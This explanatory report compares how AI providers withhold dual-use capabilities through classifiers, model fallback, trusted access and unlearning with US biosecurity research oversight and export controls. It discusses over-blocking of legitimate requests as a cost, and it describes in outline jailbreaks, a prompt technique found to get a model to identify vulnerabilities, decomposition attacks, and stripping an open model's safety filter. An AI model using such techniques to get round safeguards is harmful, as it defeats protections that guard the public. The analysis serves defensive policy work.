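# How AI providers decide which narrow capabilities to withhold from a general product

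## What does it mean to withhold one capability from a general AI product?

An AI provider withholds a capability when it uses any technical means to keep that capability from some or all users while the product's other functions stay available. Providers are the companies that run general AI models and sell access to them through apps and through programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests. A general AI model is a single trained program that does many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software, interpreting medical results and explaining chemistry. Some of its abilities are dual use, which means they are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, skill at finding flaws in software can help engineers repair them but can also help thieves break in. A provider that judges one such ability too dangerous to offer to everyone can withhold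 it instead of shelving the whole product.

A capability is something the model can do, such as writing an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system). A request is one attempt to use a capability. The product that customers use is the model together with its safeguards. A provider decides which capabilities to withhold, but its safeguards have to act on individual requests, and much of the difficulty comes from that mismatch.

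### One model, several products

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with them, describes them as "two configurations" of one model. They share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model can do. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with extra safeguards. It offered Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

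Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate automated systems that read requests and answers and flag those in a restricted category. The restricted areas were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs), and the development of frontier (the most advanced) AI models. When a classifier flagged a request in the app, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user saw a notice of the switch. According to Anthropic, this happened on average in under 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable's performance was effectively the same as Mythos's.

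That figure is an average across all users. A virologist might see the notice on most requests, since at launch most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus, while a novelist might never see it.

Because the two products have the same weights, any gap between their test scores comes mainly from the safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the model could do and Fable to learn what the public would get. Their scores were broadly comparable except when the classifiers were triggered, in which case Fable scored about as well as Opus 4.8. The successors released in September 2026 show the same effect on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, and says that safeguard interventions probably lowered Fable's results.

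A provider can offer more than two products. Anthropic's launch plans included a third, for selected biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. OpenAI sells its models in a similar way. In August 2026, it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's next model, Astra.

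### The forms withholding can take

The earliest place to intervene is training. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a survey of possible restrictions, gives the example of OpenAI filtering violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for its image generator, DALL-E 2. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that capabilities are difficult to define and to remove without side effects, and that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without deleting it. Removal also affects everyone who uses the same weights, so if Anthropic had removed exploit-writing from its Mythos model, it could not have offered that capability to defenders.

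A provider can leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also use a filter outside the model to check inputs or outputs. Early filters were crude. For example, Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2 turned down a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

Fallback is milder than refusal because the system sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of rejecting it. The user loses only the difference in capability between the two models. Someone who asks Fable about an attack technique still gets whatever answer Opus can give within its own safeguards. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the aim as blocking "Mythos-level capabilities", which is narrower than blocking a whole subject. According to the page, the checks cover everything the model reads,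 including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a fallback. By default, the API blocks a flagged request and gives a reason, and developers have to turn fallback on themselves.

The current version still uses this arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for flagged cybersecurity requests in most applications and the newer Opus 5 for flagged biology requests.

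Trusted access programmes give verified people or organisations capabilities that are withheld from other users. Wybitul proposes grading this access by risk. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

Providers usually combine these methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection, which looks for abuse after the fact. Most of these methods work only while the provider controls the computers that run the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them outside the developer's control. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could disable its safety filter by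 removing a few lines of code.

### Two kinds of error

Every form of withholding produces both false positives, which are harmless requests that the system blocks by mistake, and false negatives, which are harmful requests that it lets through. Unlearning can damage related knowledge that a doctor needs and still leave traces that an attacker can recover. Trusted access excludes honest researchers whose countries issue no suitable certificate, and admits people who have good credentials but intend harm.

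A provider can choose, to some extent, whether to block more harmless requests or let more harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places requests on a scale from clearly benign, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, and they deliberately block a safety margin of probably harmless ones so that fewer harmful requests get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), because a prompt that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic counts blocks inside the margin as false positives, although they result from a setting it chose.

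Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch. Dianne Penn, a product head at the company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary written at the launch, called the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, though it accepted that Anthropic was being consistent.

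Anthropic faced the trade-off again later in June, after Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Better classifiers can ease the trade-off between blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revision in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. On missed harmful requests, the company offered only a general assurance that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because users report false positives, while a missed harmful request leaves no flag to count.

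### Topics, capabilities and purposes

Withholding a capability means blocking one function within a subject and leaving the rest available, whereas a topic ban blocks the whole subject. Fable 5's first biology safeguard was close to a topic ban, and caught people asking about their lab results as well as anyone designing a virus. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard is closer to withholding a capability, since the model may look for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them. OpenAI set a similar limit for GPT-6 Astra, which at its release was allowed to do defensive work such as secure code review but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

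Providers can introduce topic bans quickly because a classifier can detect the subject of a message far more easily than it can assess what the answer would let someone do. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable back until its biology safeguards were much further along would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

Narrow blocking is also more vulnerable than broad blocking to decomposition attacks, Wybitul's term for breaking a forbidden project into ordinary-looking questions. A model will refuse to explain how to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but it may well answer a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunology student has good reason to ask that question, and a textbook may contain the answer, but the answer is also one piece of the forbidden project.

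A provider can see what a user requests but usually not why. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates this with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. The email itself is ordinary. The harmful part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. The same problem is more dangerous in biology. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Users can explain their purpose, but an attacker can give the same explanation as a legitimate user.

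Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They also favour reviewing an account's whole history, which reveals far more than any single query. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, argues that their claim is too general, because some measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the conditions of use. Wybitul agrees that context is missing but looks for it in identity checks and professional certificates that are hard to fake.

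Their argument shows that a model cannot sort honest users from dishonest ones by reading their messages, but withholding can still work because a provider can refuse both. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes this approach to help towards mass-casualty weapons. The model should decline even when the person is probably a legitimate vaccine researcher, since the risk of assisting someone malicious is too high. Each answer is in effect a policy towards everyone who might send the same words, and if the possible harm is large enough, it can outweigh the benefit to many honest researchers even when very few senders are attackers. The balance is different for lesser harms, and the same document counts refusing a reasonable request by citing "possible but highly unlikely harms" as a failure.

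Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI, when deciding which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad. A list-based control restricts named items or topics no matter who asks for them, much like a topic ban. End-use controls restrict an item based on what the buyer will do with it, and end-user controls restrict it based on who the buyer is. Trusted access is similar to these. A catch-all control restricts unlisted items when the supplier knows, or the authorities have told it, that the buyer intends a prohibited use.

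### The questions a decision has to answer

A provider first needs to establish marginal uplift, which is how much the capability adds to what a harmful actor could already achieve with other available tools and information. Assessments of uplift can quickly become outdated. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available on the internet. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities found nowhere else. Uplift is closely tied to substitution, which means getting the same help from another model, tool, publication or expert when one provider withholds it. If good substitutes are easy to find, attackers lose little when a provider withholds the capability.

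Providers weigh this against legitimate demand, which is the amount and value of lawful, beneficial work that uses the capability. How much of that work a restriction prevents depends on separability, or whether the provider can block the dangerous function without also blocking related useful ones. It also depends on exceptions, meaning who can still use the capability and what proof they must provide.

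Providers currently make most decisions about which capabilities to withhold, and they have customers to keep and rivals to worry about. Two of Fable's four restricted areas, distillation and frontier model development, cover work that those rivals do.

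## What has oversight of dual-use research shown about judging risk in advance?

Biologists had to decide what to withhold long before AI companies did. Research on pathogens can help someone make a weapon as well as a vaccine, and for two decades the United States has tried to identify the riskiest projects early. Lists of dangerous pathogens and results gave reviewers a workable way to choose projects for a closer look. But reviewers have applied the vaguer parts of the rules inconsistently, and experts still disagree about the value of the best-known experiments more than a decade after their publication.

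### Seven experiments of concern

The usual starting point is the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should need approval from Institutional Biosafety Committees, the local panels that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions. These were experiments that would:

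- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of species it infects
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The list describes results rather than organisms or motives, so a panel can check a proposal against it without guessing what the scientist intends. The committee preferred "communication channels" between scientists and government to bans on areas of research, partly because biodefence research, which is meant to protect people, was likely to raise the hardest dilemmas. It also warned that rules for US researchers alone would achieve little because the knowledge and tools were already widespread.

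The committee proposed a national advisory body above the local panels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. The government created this body as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

### The H5N1 papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011, when two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) submitted papers on H5N1 to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but at the time it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, a standard stand-in for humans in flu research.

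In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members argued that a pandemic could do enormous harm and that nobody could take the details back after publication. Opponents answered that health workers tracking bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for, and that other scientists needed the full results to test drugs and vaccines. They also doubted that the details would stay secret. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, because no one had a practical system for deciding who should receive the withheld parts.

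The board changed its mind at the end of March after reviewing revised manuscripts and receiving new briefings. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and twelve to six to support publishing Fouchier's in full. The majority now thought that the data would not immediately enable misuse and that the benefit for surveillance was clearer than it had seemed. The difficulty of sharing details selectively also influenced the decision. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

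The experiments had not changed between December and March, but the board had a better account of the results. It had also learned that no system existed to carry out its compromise of sharing full details only with trusted readers. The board was also acting late, after the work was finished and reviewers and colleagues already knew about it.

Even in hindsight, experts disagree about the benefits and harms of gain-of-function research of concern, which gives a pathogen new or stronger traits that could make it more dangerous to people. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew on a literature review and interviews with eight experts. Two of the written sources described the H5N1 papers as valuable because they identified the types of mutation that could let the virus spread through the air. Others argued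 that such studies had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug. The experts split four to four on whether this kind of research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. None of the written sources identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, although one expert blamed it for COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

### From listed agents to a test of consequences

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, as the board was reconsidering the papers. That policy covered reviews by federal funding agencies, and a companion policy in 2014 assigned duties to universities and other institutions. Under both, a project needed extra review if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and could be expected to produce one of seven listed effects, most of them similar to the Fink committee's. Reviewers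 then judged whether someone could misapply the results to cause serious harm. If so, the researchers had to write a plan for reducing the risk, which might mean redesigning the experiment.

The list and the question about effects work well together because anyone can check whether a pathogen is on the list, and the question lets most routine work on that pathogen continue. But a fixed list leaves out whatever its drafters did not think to include. The coronavirus that causes SARS, for example, was not among the fifteen listed.

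In October 2014, after the H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated safety lapses in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), 14 institutions received a total of 18 letters about the pause. It ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease, and that scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent. A department-level panel had to review such projects before they were funded. One criterion was that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same scientific question equally well.

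GAO found that NIH had referred only four projects to that panel by July 2025. Researchers made three of them acceptable by changing them or removing elements, and the fourth received no funding. Asking for a safer method is useful, but the panel found no feasible one in two of the four cases, where it recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

In May 2024 the White House announced a single policy to replace these rules. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern and extended the list to every agent and toxin that federal law already regulated as a severe threat. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and added department-level review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

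### The rules in late 2026

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy on dual-use research was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Other research of this kind had to stop until a new policy was in place. When NIH carried out the suspensions in June, it accepted no requests for exceptions.

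The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents.

The new policy covers any biological agent, not a list of pathogens. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes, which include re-creating extinct pathogens, largely repeat the older lists of effects. Work that could lead to one of them must go to a new independent review body, which checks that it falls outside the ban and should normally answer within 90 days.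 The drafters call this a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Like the catch-all rules in export control, the policy can apply to items that are not on any list.

The policy is in force, but much of the system for carrying it out was still not in place in the autumn. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, keeps suspended projects on hold until both exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described those projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. Separate federal rules on exports and on handling the most dangerous agents still apply.

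The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, even when it uses software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology rather than prohibit funding for it. An AI provider therefore can't simply copy its biology restrictions from the policy, because it has to decide about the advice and design work that may come before the restricted experiments.

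### Missed cases and unnecessary reviews

Nobody has a reliable count of dangerous projects that escaped review. The most prominent candidate is a study of modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH funded through the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation. Critics say that the 2014 pause should have covered it and that the 2017 panel should have reviewed it. Defenders reply that the work did not enhance transmissibility, because the original virus could already infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two sides disagreed about whether the same published experiment met the definition.

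Auditors found the same problem in the rules. Under the 2017 framework, agencies had to refer work that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pathogens. GAO reported in 2023 that HHS had set no standard for interpreting the phrase, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended a standard, but HHS had not adopted one by December 2025. Meanwhile, NIH was supporting about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the agents on the older dual-use list. Most of these would not have qualified as work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, so four referrals may have been the right number, but no one can check this from the public record.

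The rules did not cover some other work at all, because most of them apply only to federally funded research. In 2023, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens was in the private sector.

The 2026 policy gives reviewers more help with judging probability. An outcome counts as a potential one if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The consequences remain much vaguer, and range from overwhelmed hospitals to lost trade in a farm commodity. On its page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the federal preparedness agency ASPR calls the result "a single, clear standard". But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too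 strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions.

Broad rules also cover much harmless work. In *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, West and Bohn (2025) expected the 2024 policy to increase local panels' caseloads substantially, in part because it removed an exemption for small quantities of toxins. Both speak for the people who would have had to do that work, but the policy's terms clearly widen its scope. The 2025 suspensions are more direct evidence, because they stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, as 虎嗅网 reported. Some of the halted work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

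Penalties may push reviewers further towards caution. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Reporting a harmless project takes only time and paperwork, so a sensible researcher will report doubtful cases or avoid the subject. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, predicted a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

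### Two ways to compare technologies

Rules like these help with individual projects, but deciding whether a whole technology needs restricting, and whether restrictions could work, requires a more general method. The arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker offered one in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a collection of case studies he edited.

Tucker rated the risk of misuse by how accessible the technology is, how easily someone could misuse it, how much harm could follow and how soon. He then rated governability, or how far anyone can control the technology, by whether it consists of equipment or intangible knowledge, how mature it is, how fast it is advancing, whether it combines several fields and how widely it has spread between countries. Strict rules make sense when both ratings are reasonably high. If a technology is dangerous but hard to govern, a legal ban may achieve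 little, and professional norms or monitoring may be the only options.

The ratings are only high, medium or low, and two people can easily disagree about them. The separation is still useful for AI because the same skill, such as writing exploits, can be governable in a model that runs on the provider's own servers but not in an open-weight one.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked a narrower question about when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They considered whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could understand and apply it. On the defenders' side, they considered whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how easily it can spread.

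Software flaws are often worth disclosing by this test, because a company can write a patch and send it to millions of computers, although slow updates leave some users exposed. Biological threats are harder to fix quickly, since a new vaccine has to be developed, made and given to people. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against adopting the software world's preference for openness without checking whether their own field had comparable fixes.

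Several of these points were central to the H5N1 dispute. Surveillance teams could use the mutations only if they were sequencing viruses in the field, and attackers could use the methods only if they had considerable laboratory skill. Unlike a paper, an AI model can answer questions, explain an unfamiliar step or help find out why something failed, so it may make it easier for an attacker who lacks some of that skill to use information that is already public.

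### What an AI provider can borrow

The test that pairs a topic with an effect carries over well to AI safeguards. A topic-based safeguard like Fable 5's first one for biology would let most harmless requests through if it also checked whether the answer would help make a pathogen more transmissible or defeat a vaccine. The provider would need to define these effects with worked examples, because people who label a classifier's training data can disagree about a phrase like "reasonably anticipated", just as funding officials did. It would also need a way to catch dangerous requests on unlisted topics.

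The H5N1 case strongly supports reviewing a capability before release. Like a funder reviewing a proposal, a provider testing an unreleased model still has time to change the plan. Unlike the advisory board, it can also give the full version to selected recipients and a more limited one to others, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable.

Providers can also look for a safer way to provide the same benefit. An engineer who wants to fix a software flaw may need an explanation and a patch, but not a working exploit. Someone testing whether the patch stops real attacks may need the exploit itself, much as two of the four HHS projects had no safer method. A provider has to consider an exception for such users.

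Under the 2026 policy, the review body may each year check a random sample of up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers said their work was not dangerous. A provider could similarly check a random sample of the requests its classifiers passed, to estimate roughly how many harmful ones they miss. The sample could be far smaller than 25%, but users would have to accept reviewers reading some innocent conversations.

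Case-by-case judgement is much harder to transfer to AI providers. A biology reviewer sees a written plan for a whole project, with the names of the staff and an institution that can lose its funding. The HHS panel considered four such projects in more than seven years. An AI provider handles millions of requests, often from people it knows only by an email address, and has to answer each in seconds. Decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, also have no close equivalent in grant applications. A provider can use careful human review when it sets the rules for a capability or admits an organisation to trusted access, but it has to automate that judgement for ordinary requests.

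Providers have one advantage over review panels because they handle far more cases. A panel cannot estimate how often it is wrong from four cases, but a provider can measure false positives across thousands of requests and correct them quickly. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier within three months of launch, while HHS left the meaning of "reasonably anticipated" unsettled for eight years.

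## How do export controls decide with lists, end uses and catch-all rules?

Export control is closer to an AI provider's daily work than research review is, because the seller makes most of the decisions. A company that sells pumps or software abroad checks each order itself and applies to the government for a licence only when the rules require one. The rules combine a list of sensitive goods with questions about the buyer and the buyer's plans, so most orders proceed without a licence application, but a seller may still have to stop an order for an unlisted item.

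The main US rules for dual-use goods are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces them. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which here means know-how such as designs and instructions.

### The steps of a US export decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Steps for Using the EAR* takes exporters through a fixed series of questions. An early question is whether the regulations apply. Technology and software that the public can already obtain are mostly exempt, although BIS still controls files for producing firearms and some encryption software.

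The exporter then classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, from nuclear materials to space vehicles. Each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Exporters can ask BIS for a ruling, but a company that misclassifies its product still needs any licence the correct classification requires. Products that fall under the regulations but match no entry get the label EAR99. BIS also has a temporary series of codes for items it wants to control while it decides whether to list them permanently.

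The exporter then looks up the item's destination in a table called the Country Chart, which has a column for each reason for control. Gravity meters, for example, are on the list for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. If there is an X beside the destination in any of those columns, the exporter needs a licence unless a published exception applies.

Finally, the exporter asks who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Both questions apply to every item under the regulations, including EAR99 goods, and the usual licence exceptions generally don't apply if the recipient or use is restricted. So a product on no list may need a licence because of its buyer, even though a listed gravity meter may go to a friendly country without one.

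### Prohibited uses and prohibited buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security collects its end-use and end-user rules in Part 744 of the regulations. The rules cover more items when the danger is greater. They cover any item under the regulations if it is for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in Russia. For military uses in China, they cover only the products on a separate list.

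Part 744 also applies to services. The 2011 edition barred Americans from any "contract, service, or employment" they knew would directly assist a chemical or biological weapon (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2011). The ban on supporting weapons programmes applies to Americans even when the technology is public and otherwise exempt. Support of this kind is probably the closest parallel in export law to an AI model's answer, which may contain only published facts and still help someone by selecting and explaining them.

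The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive some or all US goods. A listed company can try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50% owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule that November for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027, so for now ownership alone doesn't bring a listed company's subsidiary under the restrictions.

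### What an exporter "knows"

Many of these rules apply only if the exporter knows about the bad use or the bad buyer. *Definitions of Terms*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines knowledge as including both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them.

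The Bureau of Industry and Security gives no figure for a "high probability". Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have replaced that phrase with "more likely than not" and added a test of what a reasonable person would have known. The definition of "knowledge" in force in August 2026 still had the old wording.

*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), offers more practical help. It describes red flags, which are circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. Examples are a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for something people normally finance, and a customer who knows little about how the product performs but still wants it.

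An exporter can generally take the customer's word, with no duty to investigate, unless there is a red flag. The exporter must then ask about the red flag and decide whether the answer explains it. An exporter that still has concerns should either drop the sale or give BIS the facts and wait.

The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind". A firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use will usually be in more trouble for it. Because BIS can treat one employee's knowledge as the firm's, companies need a way to pass warnings up to someone who can act on them.

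### How an ordinary freezer comes to need a licence

Suppose a US company makes laboratory freezers that match no entry on the control list, and a trading firm in a country under no embargo orders six. Nothing about the order looks odd, so the company ships them without a licence.

Suppose instead that the trading firm has no laboratory, turns down installation and won't name the final user. The company has to ask about these red flags. If the firm replies that the freezers are for a hospital, and the hospital confirms it, the sale can go ahead. If the firm names a state institute that credible reports have linked to a biological weapons programme, and says the freezers will hold the programme's cultures, the company knows enough to need a licence, even though the freezers are the same.

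The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* applies here and allows no exceptions. Officials would look at the exact end use, the importing country's record and any assurances offered, and would refuse the licence if they judged that the sale made a "material contribution" to the weapons. They would therefore have to assess uplift, meaning how much six ordinary freezers would contribute to the weapons.

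BIS can also act when the company has seen nothing suspicious. It may have intelligence about the institute, and can inform the company that sales to this buyer need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk". If an official gives the notice by phone, BIS has to confirm it in writing within two working days. Freezers already at sea can't go any further until the company has a licence. These notices let the government act on information it can't publish, but the lack of a notice doesn't excuse a company that knows about a weapons programme.

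### The European version

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) also starts from a list. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*, Annex I contains the items that need authorisation, and the EU amends it periodically. Four of the regulation's articles cover items outside that annex.

| Article | Unlisted items it can cover | Concern | What triggers it |
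|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any dual-use item | Weapons of mass destruction and their missiles; military use in a country under an arms embargo; parts for military goods exported illegally | The authorities inform the exporter, or the exporter is aware of the use and reports it |
| 5 | Cyber-surveillance items | Internal repression; serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | The same, with awareness coming from the exporter's own checks |
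| 9 | Items that one member state chooses | Public security, including terrorism; human rights | A national measure, such as the state's own control list |
| 10 | Items on another member state's list under Article 9 | The same as Article 9 | The authorities inform the exporter |

Under Article 4, if the freezer company were German and became aware of the weapons programme, it would have to tell the German authorities, who would then decide whether the sale needed authorisation. In the United States, by contrast, the company's knowledge creates the licence requirement without any official decision. The European authorities can also require authorisation when goods only "may be" intended for a listed use. Member states can pass national laws that also cover exporters who only have grounds for suspicion.

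The law firm Bird & Bird (2021) described Article 5 as a new catch-all with due diligence obligations. Article 5 applies to products made for covert surveillance of people. It covers a much narrower range of goods than Article 4, but it adds harms far less severe than those caused by mass-casualty weapons.

Articles 9 and 10 let one country act before the others agree. In 2023 the Netherlands used Article 9 to put some advanced chip-making machines on a national control list, and Article 10 allows other member states to rely on such lists. AI providers have no equivalent procedure for adopting a competitor's finding that a capability is dangerous.

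### The controls on intrusion software

The clearest case of a list that caught the wrong people concerns hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and write them into their own laws. In December 2013, its members added an entry on "intrusion software", after researchers had documented how European companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

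The US Bureau of Industry and Security's version of the definition covers software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or divert a program to run instructions from outside.

That description fits both spyware and an ordinary security tester's exploit, because testers usually prove that a flaw is serious by making the program run instructions it shouldn't. The negotiators foresaw part of this problem, so they exempted debuggers and reverse-engineering tools and left intrusion software itself off the list. The entry covered products for creating, operating and delivering that software, and the technology for developing it. But technology includes written explanations, and a researcher who reports a flaw may have to explain exactly how to exploit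 it.

BIS proposed its version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS would normally have refused licences for products that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

Nearly 300 people and organisations commented, many of them working in defensive security. Google's security staff warned that the company might need thousands of licences, and argued that nobody should need one to report a bug to get it fixed. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as an export even within the United States, so an international team could have needed permission to discuss its own findings.

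The objectors had a commercial interest, and because the proposal never took effect, no one knows how many licences BIS would have refused. Experience in Japan and Italy provides some evidence, though. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of legal uncertainty over Japan's version of the controls. Italy gave a broad export licence to Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted the entry, and didn't withdraw it until 2016.

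The United States dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to respond to a cyber incident or for vulnerability disclosure, which means working on a flaw with those responsible for fixing it. The entry on software had covered tools that operate or communicate with intrusion software. The members narrowed it to tools for "command and control" of that software, which are closer to what spyware companies sell.

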